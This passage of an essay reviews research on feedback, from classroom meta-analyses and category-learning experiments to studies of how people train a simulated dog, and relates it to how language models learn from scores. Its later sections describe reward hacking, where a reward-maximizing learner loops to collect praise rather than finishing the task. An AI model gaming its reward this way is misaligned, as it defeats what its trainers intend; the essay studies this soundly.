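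One of those other kinds was answer-until-correct feedback, in which the learner keeps trying until she gets the answer right. It had small to large effects, although it only marks each attempt right or wrong. The learner still ends up with the right answer, as she would with correct-answer feedback. Evaluation can apparently teach much of what instruction would if the learner can keep guessing, which is easy with four options on a screen but harder with an essay.

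Reviewers disagree about whether a bare tick or cross helps at all. Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 digital feedback interventions and concluded that any simple feedback, including verification, is better than none. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.05 for a tick or cross alone, unless the value of such feedback depends heavily on the task.

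### The largest recent synthesis

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, collected 994 effect sizes from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. Half of the effects date from 1985 or earlier. After removing 35 extreme values, they found an average effect of 0.48. They could assign a type of feedback to only about a third of the effects, and they used three classes:

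| Class | Number of effects | Average effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback is more effective the more information it contains. The classes in the table don't correspond to evaluative feedback, instructive feedback and explanation, so they can't be read as a ranking of the three. Corrective feedback, as they define it, typically includes both a right-or-wrong judgment and the correct answer, and it can include a demonstration of how to perform a skill. It therefore combines evaluative and instructive feedback. Its average effect of 0.46 could mean that judgments and correct answers both work moderately well, or that half the effects came from judgments alone, at 0.05, and half from correct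 answers, at 0.87.

High-information feedback contains everything in the corrective class and adds advice on how pupils can manage their attention, emotions or motivation as they learn, so it is unclear which part accounts for its effect size of 0.99. The lowest class consists of pleasant or unpleasant consequences that carry very little information about the task. Numerical rewards in reinforcement learning are not consequences of this kind, so pupils' reactions to treats or punishments are a poor guide to what a language model learns from scores.

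The results also vary within each class. The $I^2$ statistic, which is the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was 83% overall and still between 69% and 81% within the three classes. Two trials of corrective feedback can therefore have quite different effects for reasons that the classification doesn't capture. Before extreme values were removed, 17% of all effects were negative.

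Published studies probably also exaggerate the benefits. The results of small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the true average, unless journals reject the disappointing ones. Wisniewski and colleagues found a lopsided scatter among journal articles but not among dissertations, which students have to finish whatever the results. The average effect was 0.49 in journals and 0.36 in dissertations. Studies that only tested pupils before and after the feedback averaged 0.63, compared with 0.42 for those with a control group, presumably because pupils improve over time anyway. These biases suggest that 0.48 is too high, but they would change the ranking of the classes only if they affected some classes more than others.

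Some of the extreme values were plainly errors. An earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning had included an effect size of 11.98, which would mean a gain of 180 points on the test above. Wisniewski and colleagues checked the original study but could not find where the number came from, and the meta-analyst did not reply to them.

### When a cross is enough

A single experiment with random assignment avoids comparing mathematics lessons with language lessons. *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?* (Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues, 2005) reports one that Marsh et al. (2012) call among the most thorough on the subject. The researchers taught 258 online volunteers 20 words of Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda, showing each word twice with its English translation. Most volunteers then took two tests on the words, and all took a final test a week later.

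During the first two tests, one group saw the correct translation for five seconds after each answer. A second group saw only the word "correct" or "incorrect". Two more groups got no feedback, one with a five-second pause and one without, and a fifth group skipped these tests. Only the people who saw correct translations improved from the first test to the second. For words they had got wrong, seeing the translation made recall a week later almost six times as high as with no feedback (a 494% increase). Seeing only "correct" or "incorrect" worked no better than no feedback. For words people had already got right, the kind of feedback made little difference.

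A cross probably helped little here because it rules out only one English word and leaves thousands, and a learner who has forgotten the translation can't work it out. Pashler and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with obscure facts, which learners can't work out either.

Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, gave second- and third-graders problems such as 4 + 5 + 3 = 4 + __. The answer is 8, but many children write 12 or 16 because they read the equals sign as an instruction to add up the numbers. All 108 children in the first experiment had got every such problem wrong on an earlier test. The experimenters taught half of them a correct method and gave the other half an unrelated task. Each child then worked through 12 problems, either with feedback on whether their answers were right or with no feedback, and afterwards took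 a test.

| Average test score | With right-or-wrong feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Children who had not learned a method | 50% | 18% |
| Children who had learned a method | 62% | 81% |

Ticks and crosses nearly tripled the untaught children's scores. Without feedback, 41% of them used the same wrong method on every problem with numbers to add on both sides of the equation, while none of those who got crosses did. There are only a few obvious ways to combine four numbers, so a child who gives up one wrong method has a fair chance of finding a right one. The gains were similar on problems that differed from the practice ones, such as those with subtraction, so the children had learned more than a set of answers.

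Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson also tested whether the children understood what the equals sign means and how equations are built, and feedback made no reliable difference to those results. This is about as close as these trials come to separating a procedure that produces correct answers from the idea behind it. It suggests that children can find a method that works, even on unfamiliar problems, without better understanding why it works. However, with groups of about 25 children, the trial could easily have missed a small improvement in understanding.

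More surprisingly, the lower row of the table shows that children who already knew a method did 19 points worse if someone told them whether their answers were right. Switching from evaluative to instructive feedback did not remove the harm in the second experiment. The experimenters taught every child the method, and the feedback groups also got the correct answers, either after each problem or at the end. The children who got no feedback still did best, averaging 83% on the problems, compared with 78% for immediate answers and 71% for answers at the end. On the questions about concepts, they averaged 53%, compared with about 40% for both feedback groups.

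Immediate feedback led the taught children to try more wrong methods, which may have competed with the right one. For example, a child who gets a cross for a slip in addition might conclude that her method was wrong. But feedback at the end also did harm, even though it came too late to change how children tackled the practice problems. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson suggest that the children used up their attention processing information they already had, or that crosses shook their confidence. The children's own ratings supported neither idea, but they could hardly have detected a loss of confidence, since 82% of the children rated themselves as positively as possible. The harm may be limited to tests taken right after the lesson and to the single type of problem studied in all of this work.

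### Feedback that lowers performance

Feedback does harm fairly often. A 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi covered 131 studies, many of them outside classrooms. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) reports that the meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.38 over 470 comparisons, 32% of which were negative.

Kluger and DeNisi attributed the negative effects to where feedback directs a person's attention. Feedback shows people a gap between what they did and what they were supposed to do. They can work on closing it if the feedback keeps their attention on the task, but they have less attention left for the task if the feedback makes them think about themselves, such as whether they are stupid or what the teacher will think of them. People can also close the gap by lowering their goal or giving it up, which relieves the discomfort without teaching them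 anything.

The figures that Hattie and Timperley reproduce mostly fit this account. Feedback had an average effect of 0.47 when it posed little threat to self-esteem and 0.08 when it posed a large one. Feedback designed to discourage people lowered performance, with an effect of −0.14. Praise had an effect of only 0.09, perhaps because it too is about the person. The average effect of feedback was 0.55 on simple tasks but only 0.03 on very complex ones, which suggests that it may do little to improve essays. As with the other meta-analyses, these are comparisons between studies that differed in many respects.

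Grades seem likely to direct pupils' attention to the self. Shute (2007), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, writes that feedback tends to impede learning when it includes grades or overall scores that show a pupil's standing among her classmates. In the best-known experiment, the psychologist Ruth Butler (1988) gave Israeli schoolchildren individual comments on their work, numerical grades, or both. The children who received only comments did better on later tasks than those who received grades, with or without comments.

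This result is hard to reconcile with the view that feedback works better the more information it contains. A comment with a grade contains more information than the comment alone, yet the children learned less from it. They may have looked at the grade and not read the comment. In a study by Peterson and Irving (2008), which Swart and colleagues mention, most secondary pupils said they wanted feedback that would help them improve, but many admitted that they ignored or forgot it because they cared mainly about the grade.

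Rewards may do similar harm. Hattie and Timperley cite a meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) in which tangible rewards such as stickers reduced pupils' interest in the task for its own sake. The effect size was −0.68 for interesting tasks and 0.18 for boring ones, where rewards slightly raised interest. A pupil who used to enjoy tracking down sources but now does it for stickers has less reason to do it when there are no stickers.

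These explanations depend on pride, embarrassment and boredom, so they are a poor basis for predictions about language models. But any learner, including a language model, is limited in what it can deduce from a cross next to a wrong answer.

### Sadler on the teacher's concept of quality

Most of the trials measure how feedback changes scores. In *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989), the Australian education researcher Royce Sadler asked why pupils often fail to improve even when their teachers' marks are accurate. He argued that pupils need a concept of quality roughly similar to the teacher's, the ability to compare their work with it while they are still producing the work, and some ways of closing the gap. A grade gives them the result of the teacher's comparison but not the standard behind it.

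Sadler did not think teachers could solve this by writing the standard down, because experienced teachers judge complex work by many criteria, some of which they notice only when a piece of work violates them. He recommended combining written descriptions with examples of varying quality, and he especially emphasized letting pupils judge work themselves, with the teacher's guidance. The pupil with the invented references might mark a classmate's essay, look up the books it cites and discover that two of them don't exist. She can then check the references in her own next essay before anyone else reads it.

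This advice mixes the two kinds of feedback, because the pupil practices evaluating and the teacher instructs her in how to do it. RLHF trains only the reward model to judge, not the policy.

Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.85 for feedback between pupils, compared with 0.47 for feedback from teachers to pupils. This is compatible with Sadler's advice, but the 0.85 figure comes from only eight studies with widely differing results. Pupils who exchange feedback also usually both give and receive it, so the benefit may not come from practice in judging.

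A direct test of Sadler's argument would compare pupils' judgments of unfamiliar work with their teacher's. The trials seldom measure this. Of the effects whose outcomes Wisniewski and colleagues could classify, nearly four out of five concerned school achievement, memory or performance on cognitive tests, and most of the rest concerned motivation. A pupil can do well on such tests without being able to say what makes an answer good. Psychologists can check this more easily in laboratory tasks where people have to discover a hidden rule.

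Tests of transfer to new problems are more useful here, and pupils given explanations did best on them. A pupil who solves problems she hasn't seen must have learned at least part of the rule behind the answers. But the answer key is always right, so even a high score can't show whether she would still follow the rule if her grader made mistakes. The standard trial also gives pupils no weaknesses to exploit, though some pupils have found and exploited weaknesses in tutoring software.

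## Laboratory experiments on whether people learn the rule

An experimenter who invents the rule behind the answers knows exactly what the learner is supposed to discover, whereas a teacher marking essays seldom does. Psychologists have designed tasks with invented rules since the 1950s. They let people practice with some form of feedback, then remove the feedback or change the payoffs and use people's behavior to infer what they have learned.

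### Seeing the answer before or after a guess

A guide can teach a birdwatcher to tell two kinds of warbler apart by naming each bird before she looks at it, or by letting her look and guess before telling her the name.

Gregory Ashby, Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil (2002) compared these two ways with 80 people at the University of Texas, who learned to sort lines of different lengths and angles on a screen into categories A and B. For half of the people, one feature was enough to separate the categories, as in "A if the line is short, B if it is long". For the other half, the category depended on length and angle together, in a way that is hard to put into words. Someone in this half could still get about 80% of the lines right by looking only at the length or only at the angle.

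Each person went through ten blocks of 80 lines. Training blocks alternated with blocks in which everyone sorted lines without feedback. During training, the correct letter appeared either just before or just after each line. Some people also had to press a key for A or B on each training trial, and others only watched.

In the last test block, people who saw the letters afterwards got 92.0% of the lines right, compared with 85.5% for those who saw them first. The difference came almost entirely from the categories that combined length and angle. The order hardly mattered where a simple rule was enough, and it made no difference when Ashby and colleagues gave 20 more people a harder version of the simple-rule task.

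Ashby and colleagues also worked out which strategy best explained each person's answers, looking at people who had pressed keys and whose categories combined both features. In the last two test blocks, a rule that can be put into words, such as one about length alone, best explained 70% of the results when the letter had come first and 30% when it had come afterwards. Each group had only ten people, but the comparison suggests that people who see the answer first are more likely to settle for a simple rule that is right most of the time. People seem to start with such rules anyway. In an earlier experiment, Ashby and other colleagues gave people the same lines with no feedback. Everybody found the simple rule when it was the right one, but nobody found the combined rule.

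The 2002 paper compares "observational training" with "feedback training", but both groups saw the correct letter on every training trial, whatever they did, so it does not compare instructive with evaluative feedback. The experiment varied when the letter appeared and whether people had to respond. Pressing a key made no reliable difference, and even people who only watched did better when the letter came second. They may have been guessing silently. If so, the benefit came from comparing their own guess with the answer, which is compatible with purely instructive feedback.

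Ashby and colleagues had a different explanation, based on a theory that people learn categories with two separate brain systems. One system tests rules that people can state, and it can use a letter that comes at any time. The other gradually links what people see to what they do. It depends on a reward signal shortly after the response, so a letter that comes first is of little use to it.

Psychologists still disagree about whether there are two systems. In later experiments that removed some incidental differences between the two tasks, training with the letter second could be better for both kinds of category. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar dispute about delayed feedback in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025). Delays had seemed to harm learning only for categories that people can't put into words.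 But this contrast disappeared in an experiment where the rule people could state also involved two features, though the pictures were different too. The important difference may therefore be how many features the learner has to combine, rather than whether she can state the rule.

Being able to state the rule matters when a teacher wants to explain it. Ashby later found that describing the best strategy beforehand helped people much more with simple rules than with combined categories. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* reports that explanations typically teach concepts better than ticks and crosses or correct answers do, which matches the education trials. It also says that learners who have to guess first and then take in an explanation may have too much to process at once.

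### When correct answers don't convey the rule

In the line task the letter was always right and the rule had no exceptions. Many real judgments depend on several clues, none of them fully reliable, as when a doctor estimates how ill a patient is. To study these, psychologists show people a few numbers, called cues, and ask them to predict another number. The experimenter might generate the true value $y$ from two cues, $a$ and $b$, like this:

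$$y = 3a + b + e$$

Here $e$ is a random error. The learner has to discover that the first cue counts three times as much as the second. In the standard version, she sees the true value after every prediction, which psychologists call outcome feedback.

People often learn the weights poorly this way, even over many trials. In 1973, Kenneth Hammond, David Summers and Donald Deane reported that outcome feedback can make predictions worse. People whom the experimenters had taught how the cues related to the outcome predicted better if they didn't also see the true value each time.

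It is easier to see how a correct answer could do harm with some numbers. Suppose a learner already knows the weights and both cues are 5, so her best prediction is 20. The random error typically moves the true value up or down by about 10 (its standard deviation), and this time the value turns out to be 31. If she concludes that her weights were too low and predicts 31 when the same case comes up again, she adds the old error to the new one. With errors of this size, a learner who always repeats the last true value will be off by about

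$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$$

instead of 10. She would have done better to ignore the feedback.

Hammond and others had published an equation in 1964 that helps to separate knowing a rule from applying it. In its simplest form, for rules and judgments that are both weighted sums, it is

$$r_a = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

The learner's accuracy, $r_a$, is the correlation between her predictions and the true values. $G$ measures how well her weights match the right ones, $R_e$ measures how predictable the outcome is, and $R_s$ measures how consistently she applies her weights. Suppose $R_e = 0.9$. A learner with perfect weights ($G = 1$) who applies them erratically ($R_s = 0.6$) has an accuracy of $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. A learner with worse weights ($G = 0.6$) who applies them with perfect consistency ($R_s = 1$) also gets 0.54, although only the first learner has found the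 rule. Researchers can tell the two apart by estimating each learner's weights from her predictions.

Cognitive feedback, the alternative to outcome feedback, describes relationships instead of giving the answers to single cases. William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed the research on it in 1989. They distinguished three kinds of information: information about the task, such as how strongly each cue relates to the outcome; information about the learner, such as how strongly she has been relying on each cue; and information about how well her predictions matched the outcomes overall. They concluded that the improvement in people's judgments came from the information about the task, and that telling people how they had been using the cues did little.

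Outcome feedback is instructive, because the true value is the same whatever the learner predicted. These experiments are therefore evidence that people can see a long series of correct answers without learning the criterion, at least when the answers are noisy. People did better when the experimenter told them the criterion than when they were given answers, but this is less impressive because they had to apply the weights but not infer them.

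Even telling people about the task doesn't always help. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, from the Oregon Research Institute, describes an experiment in which the cues and outcomes were two-valued categories, like "fever or no fever", rather than numbers. Each of the 972 participants made 300 predictions and saw the outcome every time. Most groups also received periodic summaries, for example of how the cues and outcomes had been related so far. None of the summaries improved their predictions, and all except a report of the percentage they had got right made them worse.

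*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Weston, Newell and colleagues, 2009) tried to explain why extra feedback usually helps people predict numbers but not categories. In three experiments, it helped with categories when people could use it to infer which way each cue pointed, such as whether a fever made the illness more or less likely. People then seemed to add up the cues for and against. The true rule was not a sum, so they had improved their predictions by using a simpler rule. The people who sorted lines by length alone had also used a rule simpler than the true one.

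### Instructions and payoffs

Behavioral psychologists have used another kind of hidden rule, a schedule that determines when pressing a button earns a reward. These tasks are useful because the experimenter can change the schedule without warning and see who notices.

In *Rule-governed behavior and sensitivity to changing consequences of responding*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) had people move a light through a maze by pressing buttons, and the points they earned gave them chances to win money. Two schedules alternated every two minutes. Under the first, every 18th press could move the light. Under the second, a press could move it only if at least six seconds had passed since the last one. Pressing three times a second can move the light 20 times in two minutes of the first schedule, but never under the second. Pressing once every six seconds can move it about 20 times under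 the second schedule but only once under the first, so the best strategy is to switch speeds. The researchers varied whether people got instructions about how fast to press.

In a companion experiment by the same group, *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction* (Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues, 1986), 55 college students worked under these two schedules for two 32-minute sessions, followed by a third session in which pressing earned nothing. Some students had received instructions about the right speeds and others had not. Students in both groups could learn to press fast and slow at the right times, so their behavior in the first two sessions could look the same. When the payoffs stopped, the students who had found the pattern for themselves changed their behavior, while those who could have got it from the instructions tended to carry on as before.

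As with the arrival of the substitute teacher, two learners who look alike under one set of conditions behave differently under another. But the students who carried on are hard to classify. They might have been loyal to a standard that didn't depend on reward, or they might simply have been rigid. "Press fast, then slowly" was a way to earn points, so once the points stopped, it had no purpose that the students knew of. If they were being rigid, they had learned a procedure and missed what it was for. The students who stopped had responded to what the schedule rewarded, as a pupil does when she stops checking her sources if nobody looks at them.

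A third possibility is that the students were responding to the payoff schedule but also trying to please the experimenter, who had told them how fast to press. Other studies have found that people give up an outdated instruction more readily if they don't get social approval for following it, or if following rules hasn't been rewarded in the past. LeFrancois, Chase and Joyce reported in 1988 that people who have practiced with a variety of instructions and schedules also adjust more readily. Some of the rigidity may therefore come from people's assumptions about what an experimenter wants, and from having practiced only one pattern.

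To separate loyalty from rigidity, an experimenter would have to tell people what the instruction was for. Suppose a pupil knows that she should cite sources so that readers can check her claims. She is loyal to the criterion if she keeps checking that her sources exist after her teacher stops marking them, and rigid if she insists on five references in an essay that needs two. The students in the button experiments had instructions about speed with no purpose except the payoff, so their persistence can't show whether they were loyal or rigid.

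Rewards can also make people persist in something that doesn't pay. In *Instructed Versus Shaped Human Verbal Behavior*, Catania, Matthews and Shimoff (1982) had students press two buttons for points they could exchange for money. One button paid after a random number of presses, so pressing faster earned more. The other paid for the first press after a random time, so pressing faster earned little extra. Between rounds, the students filled in sentences about the best way to earn points with each button. The experimenters gave some students points for sentences that came closer and closer to a chosen statement, such as "press slowly". They told other students what to write.

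The students who had earned points for a statement then pressed the buttons the way it described, even where the schedule would normally have led them to do the opposite. Among the students who had only copied a statement, pressing and writing were inconsistently related. So evaluative feedback on what students wrote led them to disregard the payoffs for what they pressed. Perhaps they took the points for a statement as confirmation that it was true. That would have been reasonable, since nobody had told them that the experimenters were also rewarding false statements. If so, they believed what they wrote rather than knowingly telling the grader what he wanted to hear, and some of them would have earned less on the buttons as a result.

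What the statement was about also mattered. *Effects of uninstructed verbal behavior on nonverbal responding* (Matthews, Catania and Shimoff, 1985) compared descriptions of how to act, such as "press fast", with descriptions of how the buttons gave points. Students who had earned points for describing how to act usually pressed the way they described. Descriptions of how the buttons gave points affected pressing less consistently, presumably because a student who can write that a button gives points after a random number of presses still has to work out that she should press fast.

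Even a learner who has worked out the schedule may not act on it. In the technical report *Instructional Influence on Human Performance*, Shimoff and Matthews asked people to write down their guesses about how the payoffs worked. People usually gave an accurate account before their pressing adapted to the payoffs, which suggests that they understood the payoffs first. But their pressing often failed to adapt even after their accounts were accurate. So a pupil may explain a teacher's criterion perfectly when asked and still not write better essays.

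### What children infer from a demonstration

The adults in the button experiments had little reason to wonder why they had received a particular instruction. Young children seem to draw conclusions from what a teacher chooses to show them and what she leaves out.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers in a museum a toy made of colored pipes. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. The toy also had a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes, and a pair of tubes that held mirrors. The experimenter told one group she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. She gave a second group the same lesson but interrupted herself right afterwards to say she had to go and write something down. With a third group, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident.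 She did not demonstrate the squeak to the fourth group. She then invited every child to play and find out how the toy worked.

| What the child saw | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| A lesson, then an interruption | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
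| No squeak | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The children who got the full lesson spent 68% of their time on the squeaker, compared with 38% for those who saw the apparent accident. They also tried fewer things in the first minute, so their shorter playing time doesn't explain the result.

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were reasonable. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy does one thing or several. If it does only one, a helpful teacher will show her that one. If it does several, a helpful teacher would probably show her the others too, and might stop after the squeak only one time in ten. After a lesson that covers only the squeak, the child should be about 91% sure that the toy does nothing else. If someone makes the toy squeak by accident, she should stay at 50%, because the accident is about equally likely whether or not the toy does anything else. An interruption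 also undermines the inference, since the teacher might have been about to continue.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson for another child, but not after overhearing one for an adult. This fits the same account, because an adult may already know about the other functions, so a teacher wouldn't need to demonstrate them.

The taught children may have suspected there was more to find but thought the experimenter wanted them to play with the squeaker. The measurements can't fully exclude this, since children acting out of obedience would also try fewer things. But the children whose lesson was interrupted heard the same words from the same adult and still explored more, which counts against this explanation.

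A learner who asks why the teacher chose a particular example can infer more from it than the example itself contains. She can also infer wrongly, as the children in the toy experiment did about the other three functions. A purely statistical account of demonstrations omits this kind of inference, which is relevant to the choice between instructive and evaluative feedback.

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of this experiment with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy that also had four functions. They added two groups of children who had to find the first function for themselves. As soon as a child found one, the experimenter took the toy away. She told one group, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and the other only "Super." Then every child could play alone.

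Children given the ordinary lesson again tried fewer kinds of action, averaging 4.4, about 2.4 fewer than children who played without intervention, after adjusting for age. Children who found a function and were then told that this was how to play tried 5.8, which wasn't reliably different from the number for children who played without intervention. They still spent 53% of their time on the function they had found, about the same as children who had seen it demonstrated. They apparently learned from the adult's comment that this function mattered, but didn't conclude that it was the only one.

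So a child may be more willing to keep exploring after approval of something she did herself than after a demonstration. The evidence is fairly weak. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in the two discovery groups who wouldn't explore or couldn't find a function, which left those groups with the more capable or adventurous ones. When they combined the groups, children who had heard "this is how this toy can be played with" after either a demonstration or a discovery tried fewer kinds of action than the others (5.1 against 6.1), so the comment may narrow exploration a little in both cases. How children interpret praise more generally depends partly on how people use it.

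In almost all of these experiments, as in the education trials, the feedback was correct, so finding the rule and satisfying the experimenter mostly required the same behavior. The exceptions are the session in which the payoffs stopped and the case in which people earned points for false statements about the buttons. Neither gave people a criterion they could keep following while the grader rewarded something else.

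Such an experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Participants would first be told that someone else will rely on their sorting. They would then learn to sort the lines from a marker who marks A as correct for every long line, including those that belong in B. Later they would sort new lines for the other person, without the marker. Participants who had inferred the criterion would put the long B lines in B, while those who had learned what the marker accepts would put them in A.

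## How people teach with reward and punishment

In most of the laboratory tasks, the experimenter set the feedback in advance. Parents, teachers and dog owners decide on theirs as they go along, and the learner has to interpret it. A pupil who gets nine out of ten can treat the mark as a reward for her essay or as the teacher's way of telling her that this is the right sort of essay. The two interpretations can lead her to behave quite differently, and psychologists have tried to find out which one teachers intend.

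### A payoff or a message

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) models a learner for each of two ways to interpret a reward. Its example is a four-year-old who uses the toilet for the first time and gets stickers from her parents. She might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get stickers. Or she might reason that her parents wouldn't give her stickers without a reason, so using the toilet must be the right thing to do.

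A learner that treats rewards as payoffs picks the action with the highest value, which is the total reward it can expect from then on:

$$Q = f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \gamma^2 f_2 + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is the reward for the next action, $f_1$ is the reward for the one after that, and so on. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the learner gives to later rewards. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms work this way.

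A learner that treats rewards as messages tries to infer what the teacher wants it to do. Suppose a dog doesn't know which of three exits at a junction is correct. Its owner praises a correct choice 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%. If the dog goes right and gets praise, the probability that right is correct rises from 33% to 82%, and praise for going right again raises it to 98%. This account also assumes that the dog wants to do the correct thing, which isn't true of every learner.

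### A loop through the garden

Both learners will press a lever if praise follows a single press, so Ho and colleagues needed a task in which one action leads to another to tell them apart. They drew a three-by-three yard of tiles, with a dog in the bottom left corner and a house in the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top (up, up, right, right). The other four tiles are a garden that the dog has to stay out of.

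The teacher can respond to each move with anything from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1). Suppose she praises the dog for following the path or leaving the garden, scolds it for moves into and within the garden, and gives it treats when it enters the house. This seems sensible, but the dog can do the following:

| Move | Where the dog goes | Feedback | Running total |
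|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Along the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | Along the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right | Along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down | Into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down | Further into the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | Out of the garden, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it began and has gained a point. Ho and colleagues call this a positive cycle, a loop that returns to its start with more reward than punishment. Walking straight to the house earns three praises and the treats, worth 2.5 points in total, and ends the lesson. Circling once before walking to the house earns 3.5 points. A dog that wants as many points as possible and has no time limit will circle forever.

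This happens only if the dog cares enough about the future. A shorter loop of four moves skips the bottom row. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight to the house is worth 2.08 to a dog at the start, and the shorter loop is worth 2.88. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the house is worth 1.00 and the shorter loop 0.87, so an impatient dog would go to the house.

A dog that treats praise as a message gets the same feedback on its first lap, but it concludes that stepping into the garden was a mistake. The next time it reaches the same tile, it tries something else. It has no reason to seek the same praise again, because it would learn nothing new from it.

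A teacher can avoid such loops if she plans carefully. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a way of doing so in 1999. Leaving out discounting, it amounts to giving every tile a height $\Phi$ and paying the dog for the change in height:

$$f = \Phi(\text{new tile}) - \Phi(\text{old tile})$$

The changes in height around any loop add up to zero. For example, if the path tiles have heights 0, 1, 2 and 3, the house 4 and the garden −1, the six moves in the table earn +1, +1, +1, −4, 0 and +1. The teacher now has to punish the step off the path four times as hard as she rewards a step along it, which few dog owners would think of doing.

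### What people do when they train the dog

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online gave feedback on single moves by 24 different dogs, which together covered every possible move in the yard. Along the loop in the table, 36 of the 39 people gave more reward than punishment, with an average total of +1.20. They apparently understood what dogs like, since about nine in ten thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback.

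Only one person gave feedback suited to a payoff-maximizing dog. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the message model predicts. Another seventeen rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which neither model predicts. The dog could then earn praise by pacing up and down. Most of these people had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't design payoffs than that they use praise to mean "that move was correct".

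In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight days. The dog made the same moves for everybody and improved regardless of the feedback it received. It walked the route perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, then went round the loop on the eighth. This time 24 of the 37 gave it a net reward for doing so, and the average was +0.67. People had been rewarding correct steps less and less as the dog improved, as if to wean it off praise.

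Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported these experiments again in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) and added several more. One addresses the objection that the scale confuses matters by mixing payoffs, such as a biscuit, with messages, such as "Good dog!" Forty people used a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and forty others used a scale of scolding and praise. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

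Another experiment extended the training. After seven perfect days, the average reward for the loop had fallen to +0.19, which could be due to chance. Teachers still rewarded individual steps along the path, though less than before. These results make the loop seem less dangerous, but a payoff-maximizing dog would probably have started circling long before it had seven perfect days.

Ho and colleagues then let people train programs that did learn from the feedback. They ran this experiment three times, with 180 people each time. Some programs maximized reward, either by trial and error or by planning ahead. Others treated the feedback as a message and considered either all 2,592 ways of assigning a move to each tile outside the house or a smaller set of plausible ones. People taught nearly all the programs to stay on the path. They could usually teach the programs that treated feedback as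 a message to enter the house too, but the reward-maximizing programs often stayed outside and collected praise. Planners, which are better at maximizing reward, were harder to teach than programs that learned by trial and error.

A simulated teacher could train all the programs by giving a large reward at the house and otherwise only punishing the dog for entering the garden or walking backward. The human teachers didn't move toward this strategy when their dogs began circling. They cut the rewards for steps along the path no more for reward-maximizing programs than for the others, and in the first of the three runs they gave the planners slightly more. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on the carpet.

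The researchers conclude that people strongly tend to use reward and punishment to communicate. I think the results could also have a more modest explanation. People may simply show approval of what they like, without any theory of how the learner will interpret it, and ten short days of training may not be enough for them to discover that the dog is circling to get praise. Either way, a learner that maximizes these teachers' approval will learn something they didn't intend.

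### What learners make of praise

These experiments studied teachers, and the learners were programs. An earlier theoretical paper, *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), argued that human learners do best to treat praise as information too. An animal that wants honey should stop walking down a path that no longer yields it. Similarly, a girl who shares her toys only to please her father should stop when he leaves the room. But if she has taken his praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she learns nothing new from his silence and can keep sharing.

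A human learner can also infer more from feedback than it directly covers. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object, which his mother knows is a knife. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he may work out that the counter and the shiny object are off limits too. A learner that only learns to rate climbing on chairs lower has no particular reason to avoid the knife.

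Children sometimes keep up a behavior after the rewards stop. Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lucy Cooke and others, in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, they were still eating more of it than children who had been offered it without a reward. In a 1978 study, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give away money they had won, and they behaved the same way two weeks later.

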